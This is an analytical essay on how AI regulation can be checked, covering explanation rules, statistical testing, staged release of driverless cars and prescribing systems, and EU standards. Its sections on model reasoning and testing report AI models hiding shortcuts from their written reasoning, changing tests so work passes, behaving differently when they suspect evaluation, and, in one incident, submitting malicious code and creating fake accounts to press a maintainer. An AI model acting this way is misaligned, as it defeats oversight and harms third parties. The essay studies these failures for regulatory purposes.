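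Nahar and colleagues conclude that practical rules are achievable in about two months. Their evidence comes from one small team judging its own work. The team used public datasets and had no real product, customers or lobbyists. It never ran the comprehension studies it came to want, and it did not recommend any single draft for general use. Nahar and colleagues themselves suggest treating their observations as hypotheses. A much larger experiment the following year tested one of these, that a detailed rule with a clear purpose leads to better explanations.

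### Whether developers can follow the rule

Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 graduate students to explain an imaginary device that screens diabetics for retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device uses a photograph of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Each student had about eight hours to write a general guide to the device and explanations of individual results. Most had experience in data science or software, and all had taken classes on explanation methods, but few were likely to know much about writing for patients.

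In the first experiment, 124 students were randomly given one of six policies. Each policy was either a single sentence or that sentence with a detailed list of requirements. Its stated purpose was to help people work with AI or to preserve their dignity, or it stated no purpose. The wording made little difference. Whichever version they received, students tended to report the model's accuracy, whether or not the policy mentioned it, and rarely named the organisation responsible, though every version required this. An early report on the same experiment, Tjaden's *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), found that length had somewhat more effect. Students with the long policy paid more attention to its specific requirements, but only 28% of them claimed that their explanation served its purpose, compared with 58% of those with the short one. These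 claims are unreliable, because students often said they had complied when they plainly had not.

In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed policy and were graded on compliance. They met more of the requirements, but only 47% gave a way to report misuse or harm. Only 20% said which personal data the device had used, although this is the simplest part of what the CJEU requires. Across both experiments, just four of the individual explanations met the required reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old.

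Grading did much less to improve quality. Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% of the students' work would make sense only to someone who knew machine learning. Students highlighted parts of the photograph in almost every individual explanation, and in nearly half of these they did not say what the highlighting meant. One student printed a row of SHAP values for the pixels along the top edge of the picture. The one clear improvement from grading was that more guides for nurses covered how the device would be used, including its possible harms. To get the marks, those students had to write about harms, which they could not do by describing only the model.

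A few students wrote good explanations. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious form of the disease, described in a sentence what was happening in the eye and advised urgent treatment. Clinicians told the researchers they preferred even less detail, with only the result, what the patient should do next and whom to call with questions. Neither approach explains how the network reached its result. A patient who needs treatment needs different information from a borrower who wants to contest a refusal, and a general duty to "explain" serves both poorly.

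The comparison between the two experiments is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison within the first. The graded students took the course in a different semester, and their instructions also told them whom to write for, so grading may not account for all of the improvement. The graded policy left out the requirement to name the responsible organisation, and compliance with that item did not rise, which suggests that grading did have an effect. The researchers, rather than nurses or patients, judged whether the explanations were clear. A medical company that risked a large fine could also hire a writer and test drafts on patients, which the students could not. The study gives good reason to doubt that developers will write useful explanations just because a policy tells them to, but it cannot show that companies would fail if the law made them prove that readers understood.

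### Checking an explanation without explaining the model

A legislature could require a bank to prove that applicants understand the notices explaining its loan decisions. The bank might have to show its notice to 200 recent loan applicants and ask them which data the bank had used, what might have changed the decision and how to challenge it. Requiring 160 of them to answer correctly would give the bank a reason to write clearly, and an inspector could repeat the test with another 200.

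This test would pass a notice that was clear but wrong. So the inspector would also have to check some of the claims against the model, which is possible if the notice gives a counterfactual. Suppose it says the applicant would have received the loan if she had owed €5,000 less. The inspector can change that entry, run the model again and see whether it approves the loan. The inspector does not need to understand the weights, and the bank cannot defend a false statement by saying it used a different method.

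A bank with 100 true counterfactuals could still pick an unhelpful one and tell a 58-year-old that she would have been accepted at 40. The law could require the bank to name changes that the applicant can make. It would also have to specify how long the statement remains valid, because an applicant may spend a year paying off €5,000 of debt and then find that the bank has replaced its model. Bordt and colleagues found that fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for another.

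These checks would make the explanation true and readable without making the decision fair. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation for *Two Means to an End Goal*. The experts stressed that explanations and rights of appeal achieve little if the policy behind a system is flawed. In the Dutch benefits scandal, a parent who had been told exactly why the model flagged her could still have had to repay a whole year's benefit over a few missing receipts.

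### When the model writes its own explanation

Both checks suit a model with a short list of inputs and a yes-or-no answer. A chatbot or an AI agent has neither, but it often writes out its reasoning as it works. This looks like what legislators want, because the reasoning is in ordinary language, concerns the specific case and appears before the answer, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards with SHAP. If an agent writes that it cannot fix a program and will change the test instead, its developer learns immediately what went wrong.

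A model's written reasoning may be incomplete. Anthropic found that Claude had internally represented situations as tests without mentioning it. Training also shapes what a model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them more than tripled, from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the training was working well. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

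A badly drafted law could encourage companies to cause the same effect deliberately. If a regulator fined a company whenever a model's reasoning mentioned cheating, the company could avoid most of the fines by training the model not to mention it. The penalty should therefore depend on what the agent did, such as altering a test or entering another company's system, and the evidence should come from records of its actions. The law could also require companies to keep the written reasoning and report any training that rewarded or penalised its content. Since Google's penalty was accidental, companies would have to check for such training, not just report what they intended.

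An auditor could then measure how reliable the reasoning is as evidence. Each year, the auditor would use the records of actions to find 1,000 cases in which an agent had taken a shortcut, and count how many the reasoning omitted. If it omitted 112 last year and 364 this year, the reasoning would have become a much less reliable guide, even if every page looked honest. The count would include only the kinds of shortcut that the auditor knew how to find in the records.

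## Whether testing can stand in for understanding

A regulator deciding whether to allow a product needs to know how often it will fail next year, which an auditor can't learn just by counting the shortcuts in an agent's records from last year. If nobody can work out the failure rate from the model's weights, the obvious alternative is to try the product many times and count the failures. Statistics limits how much this can prove, no matter how good the tests are.

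### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance p of failing each time someone uses it, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, a tester can ask how large p could be before such a run would have been very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance of 5%, the answer comes from solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

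Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes 300 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails no more than 1% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. Even that may not be good enough for a popular product. At one failure per million uses, a chatbot used 100 million times a day would fail about 100 times daily.

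The calculation is the same for a drug, a parachute or a neural network, and the tester doesn't have to know how any of them works, but testing this way can take many trials.

### Proving that a car is safe

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND found that showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars matched this rate would take 275 million miles without a death, the same figure given by the statistical rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

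Fortune (2016) reported that the most any developer had logged at the time was about 1.3 million miles. Even if nobody had died in those miles, researchers could have ruled out only death rates more than 200 times the human one. Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were no worse than people. To measure the cars' death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to wait for about 100 deaths, which at the human rate would take nearly nine billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

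Ten years later, Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company, has nearly covered that distance. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over the same distance in the same areas, human drivers would have been in about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while Waymo's cars were in about three. Luck cannot explain much of this difference. If Waymo's cars averaged eight such crashes over that distance, which is still less than a seventh of the human figure, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be only about 4%.

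The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker because deaths are rare. At the national rate in RAND's calculation, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a fleet that drove that far without a death would only just have shown that it was no deadlier than average. Results for a single city can also be too limited to prove much. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles. The human rate would predict about two, but average drivers would also have none over that distance about 15% of the time.

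Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it took its crash data from reports that NHTSA requires, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. The results also depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo includes everyone who drives on the same kinds of road, even people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A regulator might prefer a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

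The record also shows where the cars do less well. At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 crashes with other vehicles that injured someone, while 404 would be expected at the human rate. For rear-end collisions, the figures were 88 and 169, regardless of who was at fault. An engineer could tell from these figures to look at rear-end collisions first, without examining the model's weights.

Waymo's success is still consistent with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, which was about testing before release. The company collected most of this evidence by carrying paying passengers through ordinary traffic, so someone had to allow the cars on the road before that evidence existed.

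### Repeated questions and new conditions

Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, pointed out that RAND's calculation works only if the system and the way people use it stay the same (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). The rule of three also requires independent trials. A regulator who relies on a clean record must be able to defend both assumptions.

Independence is easy to lose when a company generates its tests in bulk. Suppose it tests a chatbot on three million prompts, but produced them by rewording 1,000 questions in 3,000 ways each. A model that can answer one version of a question can probably answer many of the others, so the later versions add little. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

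1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of versions of each question and r measures how closely their results go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all pass or all fail). If r is only 0.1, the three million trials are worth about 10,000. The company has then shown a failure rate below about three in 10,000, which is 300 times weaker than one in a million. An inspector can estimate r from the test results, but only if the tests produce some failures.

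Distribution shift causes a different problem, which more trials of the same kind cannot solve. Waymo notes that its cities get no appreciable snow, so its 271 million miles include almost no driving in snow. A regulator in Minneapolis could let the cars run only in summer, or let a few of them collect winter miles with a human driver ready to take over. To let the whole fleet drive through the winter, the regulator would need some reason to think that snow makes little difference to the cars. Stanovsky and colleagues say nobody has that kind of causal knowledge about deep networks.

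### Attackers

The rule of three applies to people who use a system in the ordinary way, and attackers do not. If a chatbot gave dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in a million, ordinary users would seldom come across the failure. But by the same calculation in reverse, someone who wrote a program to send it three million random prompts would have a 95% chance of finding one that worked. Attackers who learn from each attempt can find such a prompt much sooner, then reuse it and post it online.

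For security, it makes more sense to measure how much effort an attack takes. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* did this for universal jailbreaks, general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The institute's testers needed minutes to find one in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one, though they found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A regulator could require a model to withstand a skilled team for a set number of hours. But a better method of attack could invalidate the result overnight, even if the model had not changed.

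### Updates

Companies keep changing their products, and strictly speaking each new version starts with no record. Waymo decides separately whether each software release is safe enough to put on the road. Waymo says its cars now drive more than four million miles a week. At that pace, a single version would need well over a year to cover 275 million miles, and the company would probably have replaced it by then.

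Milder failures give a much faster warning. Waymo's cars are in about three injury crashes every four million miles, which they drive in about a week. Human drivers would be in about 15 over the same distance. If an update made the cars as dangerous as average drivers, the increase would probably be obvious within a week or two. This works when the same faults cause both mild and serious crashes. An update that made the cars slightly more cautious in traffic but unable to detect one kind of railway crossing would reduce weekly injury crashes, so the figures would not reveal the fault before a train hit a car.

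Waymo also treats its record as evidence that its process for approving releases is reliable, so it expects the next release to be safe. That reasoning is sound for a company making small changes to a system that does one job. It is weaker for a chatbot company that replaces the whole model, because the new model may have abilities that nobody tested for in the old one.

### Models that recognise a test

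Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they ran. Its engineers wrote that software deliberately, and researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to, because its training data includes a great deal about how people test AI and because test scenarios often look artificial.

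UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This does not mean that the model behaved differently, but Anthropic's own audit suggests that it sometimes did. Investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test, and a judge scored how strongly those signs were connected to its actions. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts the score was high enough to link the recognition to a concrete choice. For three earlier models the figure was between 32% and 36%.

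cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a regulator cannot tell how much a clean record is worth. Suppose a model passes three million trials but suspects a test in 96% of them, and suppose that suspicion makes it behave better. Only the other 120,000 trials show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The rule of three then gives a limit of one failure in 40,000 uses. At 100 million uses a day, that would allow 2,500 failures daily, where the full three million trials would have limited them to 100. The correction also assumes that the developer can identify every trial in which the model was suspicious.

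The opposite mistake is also dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked an earlier model, Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

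Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulated copies of the original setting. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence that the model does not reliably do what its developer intends, even if the model wrote that none of it was real.

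Failures are more informative than passes if a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Nine bad runs out of 43 show that a model is unsafe with those permissions. If all 43 had been clean, the failure rate could still have been as high as 7% by the rule of three, and higher if the model had recognised the test.

### Releasing a system in stages

Since nobody can run enough trials before release, a regulator can let the trials continue afterwards and control how many people they expose. The rule of three shows how. After n clean cases, the failure rate is probably no higher than 3/n, so among the next N users there should be no more than about

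N × 3/n

failures. If each stage is five times as large as the record behind it, the regulator risks about 15 failures per stage, whatever goes on inside the model. It can choose smaller steps if 15 is too many.

Utah is trying something like this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of supervision. The last column shows what a perfect record would prove:

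| Stage | Patients | What the doctor does | Highest error rate consistent with a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them | 0.6% |
| 3 | No stated number | Reviews a sample each week | Depends on the sample |

After 100 cases without an error, as many as 3% of prescriptions might still be wrong, so the 500 cases in the second stage could include about 15 bad ones. If doctors found no errors in either stage, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to 0.5%, which would still allow 50 mistakes among the next 10,000 patients. There is also a 55% chance that a harmful reaction affecting one patient in 1,000 would not occur in any of the first 600.

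These are weak guarantees, but they may be enough for acne cream. The pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne, and the system can only choose among treatments approved in advance. Even if the network failed badly, at worst it would prescribe the wrong item from a short list of mild treatments. This limit protects patients more reliably than the first 100 cases do, and an inspector can check it by reading the list.

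The record is also unlikely to be perfect. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If doctors rejected four of the first 100 prescriptions, the regulator could rule out only error rates above about 9%. Some of those rejections would be differences of opinion rather than errors, because doctors also disagree with one another.

An older Utah pilot shows how much a system's measured error rate depends on what counts as an error. Since January 2026, a system from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of about 190 common drugs. In the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one doctor approved 97% of the renewals. A regulator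 could put the error rate at 9% by counting every renewal the first doctor did not approve, or at 3% by counting only those that neither doctor approved. The doctors worked for Doctronic, the sample was small, and the state has since begun an independent review.

Both figures could also leave out the most important errors, because the reviewers judged each case on the information the system had collected. The American College of Physicians objects that a renewal request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. If the system never asks about a new symptom, the reviewing doctor may not learn of it either, and will then agree with the system. Following up a few hundred patients several months later would be a better test than asking a second doctor to read the same answers.

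The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out a schedule like Nolla's. Doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals in advance, the next 1,000 patients' afterwards, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Finding no errors would imply an error rate of at most 1.2% after 250 cases and about 0.24% after all 1,250. But Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases. If doctors reviewed only 100 of those 1,000, the second phase would provide weaker evidence than the first.

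The review plan measures how often doctors agree with the system, but supervision loosens according to the number of patients, not the rate of agreement. A better rule would make each reduction in supervision conditional on results, for example by requiring no more than two serious errors in 1,000 reviewed cases before moving to a monthly sample. However, the state receives monthly reports and can end the agreement at any time. It has been cautious so far, with doctors still checking every renewal in advance seven months after the launch.

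Updates are a weakness here as well. The agreement allows Doctronic to train the system on the outcomes of its cases. After doctors called 31% of the system's refusals too cautious, one of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more drugs. Such a change may well be an improvement, but the cases reviewed before it would no longer show how often the system approves a drug it shouldn't. Utah could require the company to return to advance review for the next 250 patients after any change to what the system approves. A company that updated its system every month might then never leave the first phase, so the state would have to decide which changes are too small to count.

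### Watching for failures after release

Staged release depends on someone noticing the failures. Doctronic must tell the state about any complaint, and about any harm it learns a renewal has caused. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the office of a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system. The office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, and noted that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled drugs. The lack of reported incidents does not rule out the weaknesses the testers found, because few patients had any reason to try to trick the system.

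A count of incidents means little without a count of uses. Regulators can compare Waymo with human drivers because they know both the crashes and the miles, though the comparison needs adjusting because NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. For AI agents, the public knows of several break-ins but not how many tasks the agents completed without one, a gap Santoro complains about. A reporting law could require developers to give both numbers, broken down by model version and the agents' permissions.

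Monitoring also has to lead to action quickly. If a prescribing system starts making one serious mistake a day and the state reads the reports monthly, about 30 patients will receive the wrong drug before anyone intervenes. The law could set a limit in advance, such as three serious errors in a week, at which the company must again have a doctor approve every prescription.

### Where testing is enough

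Testing can replace understanding when failures are common enough to count, someone notices them, and society can tolerate those that occur while evidence accumulates. Driverless taxis meet these conditions in the cities where they have driven tens of millions of miles. So does the acne service, as long as someone follows up with the patients. A hospital's scan reader can meet them too if the hospital later finds out which patients were ill and repeats the check when it buys new scanners. The bank's loan model can meet them only if the bank lends to some applicants it would normally refuse.

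Testing can stand in for understanding with some failures of general chatbots but not others. A company can measure how often its chatbot gives wrong answers about tax or medicine by checking a random sample of real conversations, which avoids the problem of artificial tests. It cannot use the same sample to show that nobody will ever extract instructions for a weapon, because a single determined person could succeed after millions of harmless conversations.

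Testing is least adequate for agents that could cause a disaster. Suppose a legislature wants the chance of a catastrophe from a powerful agent to be below one in 1,000 a year. The rule of three would require 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Running 3,000 copies for one year would not be equivalent, because the copies share the same weights and might all fail in the same circumstances. Staged release helps little, because it relies on accepting a few failures at each stage. Evaluation awareness makes testing even less adequate, because these models are also the most likely to recognise a test.

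For such agents, a regulator has to rely more on limits on what the agent can do than on the model's record. After its own incident, UK AISI concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected. An inspector can check an agent's passwords, network connections and spending limits with ordinary security methods, and can try to get around these controls without knowing the model's goals. But customers buy agents to send messages, change files and spend money, and every permission that makes an agent more useful also increases the damage it could do. Somebody then has to decide how much access to allow, using tests that may not show what the agent will do with it.

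## Whether regulators have turned general duties into standards that can be checked

Legislatures rarely decide how much access an AI agent may have, or how many wrong diagnoses are too many. They usually require systems to be "appropriately" accurate or adequately supervised, and leave regulators and standards bodies to work out what that means. Under the test proposed in Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, a rule is specific enough only if a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices.

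Suppose a law requires AI systems that read medical scans to be "sufficiently accurate", but nobody publishes a minimum accuracy figure. A maker decides that missing 8% of tumours is acceptable, writes this down and certifies that its product complies. If a patient later sues, the court may have little to compare the product with except the maker's own document. Just Security argues that such documents then define in practice what the law requires.

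This test shows whether a regulator can catch a company that breaks a rule, but not whether following the rule does any good. For example, a rule that every chatbot's name must begin with a vowel would be easy to check but useless.

### The four-fifths rule

The United States has had a checkable rule on hiring tests since 1978. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring methods that produce unjustified disparities between races or sexes, but it contains no method for measuring or justifying a disparity. Four federal agencies supplied methods for both in guidelines written for paper-and-pencil tests. Under their four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

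If an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the calculation is

0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.5

which is well below 0.8. The inspector needs only a list of applicants and a list of the people selected. The arithmetic is the same whether a manager, a written test or a deep network made the choice, so the employer cannot escape it by pointing out that nobody can explain the network.

The employer can still defend the method by showing that it predicts who will do the job well, for example by comparing employees' test scores with their later performance. This doesn't require explaining the model either, but updates to the model can make the comparison out of date. The employer also doesn't know how rejected applicants would have performed, just as a bank doesn't know whether refused borrowers would have repaid.

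The ratio can mislead when numbers are small. If an employer selects six of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is again 0.5, but a fair method that selected nine of these 20 people would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The guidelines make allowance for this. Checking one characteristic at a time can also hide a large disparity, as in this invented example:

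| | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| White applicants | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The employer selected 40% of women, 40% of men, 40% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, so every ratio of selection rates is 1.0. Yet Black women were only a third as likely to be selected as Black men. The ratio also doesn't show whether a tool works.

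According to Just Security, neither Congress nor the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of the agencies that issued the guidelines, has written an equivalent for machine learning. Federal enforcement has also weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results. That leaves more of the checking to private lawsuits, states and cities.

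### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies the same arithmetic to software. It forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so an audit would reveal the disparity in the table. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

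The law sets no minimum score, so an employer whose tool scores 0.5 complies by publishing that result, though the result might help an applicant who sues under another law. The audit also leaves out age and disability. The biggest weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly, for instance as giving the tool's output more weight than any other factor. A company can conclude that it isn't covered because its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and outsiders cannot see how much weight the recruiters really give it.

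For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell from a missing report whether an employer was breaking the law, used no such tool, or had decided that its tool was exempt. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the audits and concluded that the law had left auditors, vendors and employers to decide which tools were covered and who counted as an independent auditor.

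The city did little to find out which employers were breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for enforcing it. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because applicants seldom know that software has scored them.

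An inspector can therefore check an audit's arithmetic without trusting the employer, but must rely on the employer's judgement about whether it needs one. The city could fix this, without learning anything about neural networks, by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no scoring software. It could then inspect a sample of the employers that filed statements.

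### How European standards are meant to work

The EU has tried to do for many kinds of AI what the 1978 guidelines did for hiring tests. Since 1985, its product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, which is written by CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the reference is published. A maker can use another method, but has to show that it meets the legal requirement.

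The AI Act needs standards that can be checked, because its requirements are general and makers assess their own products for most high-risk uses. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Until a standard exists, the maker of a CV-sorting program decides what level is appropriate and then certifies that the program meets it.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards is close to Just Security's test. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. The standard's requirements should preferably apply to the product rather than to the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

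### Missed deadlines

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request with one covering ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. It gave them ten weeks, until 31 August, and they missed that deadline as well.

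The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems partly because standards were missing, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the duties for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy the EU time, and that its real mistake was to demand too much of high-risk systems in the first place.

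One standard has since taken effect. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists the others as still in development. The Parliament's researchers reported the same in October. Several have reached the "enquiry" stage, when national bodies and the public can comment on a draft.

| Subject | Standard | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
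| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, with legal effect from 14 October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German public enquiry ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In enquiry since May 2026, publication listed for January 2027 |
| Logging (automatic record-keeping) | prEN 18229-1 | In enquiry since May 2026, publication listed for May 2027 |
| Transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-2 and -3 | In development |
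| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Evaluating computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The dates in the table come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN/CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. The schedule leaves little room for delay. The quality management standard took legal effect about eleven weeks after publication. If the logging standard comes out at the end of May 2027 and takes as long, makers will have less than four months to apply it before the duties begin. The committee was due to send the draft logging standard to enquiry in February 2025 but did so 15 months late.

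To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft standard could skip its final vote if the enquiry result was positive. The committee would then address any comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a consumer group spots a loophole during the enquiry, the standard may therefore gain legal force with the loophole still in it.

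Some duties can be checked without a standard. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the regulation postponing the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that make nude images of real people without their consent, with effect from December 2026. An inspector can upload a volunteer's photograph to an app and easily recognise a forbidden result without understanding how the model works.

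### What the standards leave to the maker

The standard that has taken effect covers the maker's organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning a company's procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products and for recording who is responsible. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC welcomes it for turning the law into processes that someone can verify. An inspector can ask for the procedures and check whether staff follow them. But a company could follow every procedure and still sell a scan reader that misses too many tumours. The article of the AI Act behind this standard is about how the company is run, so the standard could not follow the Commission's preference for requirements about products.

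The risk management standard deals more directly with the product. The May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires makers to identify hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them, test the system and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Makers must use objective criteria for that decision, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two makers of hiring software could both follow the standard even if one accepted wrongly rejecting 2% of qualified applicants and the other accepted 10%.

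The draft partly passes Just Security's test. It requires makers to take account of the state of the art and includes an annex on evidence for their criteria, so an inspector could challenge a limit that a maker had set arbitrarily. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also lets the manufacturer decide what risk is acceptable, in almost the same words. For many devices, though, regulators also have product-specific standards with numerical limits, and years of results from similar products for comparison. An inspector of hiring software has much less to judge a product against.

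Accuracy raises the same difficulty. In its request, the Commission calls for "objectively verifiable criteria", but it also wants the standards to make providers "select, declare" and measure their own accuracy metrics. The choice of metric can decide the result. If ten of 1,000 scans show a tumour, a program that calls every scan healthy is right 99% of the time but finds no tumours. A provider free to choose its metric could declare the 99%. The request does allow standards to set metrics and accuracy levels for particular kinds of system where this is justified, and the draft on computer vision might do so for systems that read scans.

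The dataset standard may be easier to check. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* explains that the standard defines ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct, the qualities that Article 10 of the AI Act requires. With an agreed method, two inspectors should get the same figure for the share of missing records, but someone would still have to decide what share is acceptable.

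### Accuracy and oversight

Just Security points to a conflict between two articles of the AI Act. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, while Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. People may not be able to oversee the most accurate system well. The Act does not specify what a maker should do in that case and leaves this to the standards.

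Accuracy and human supervision do conflict, but less than they appear to, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, not the highest possible one. A maker could give up a little accuracy for a system that doctors can supervise, but nobody has published how much. If the supervisable version misses five more tumours in every 1,000 patients, a maker cannot tell which version better meets the law's requirements.

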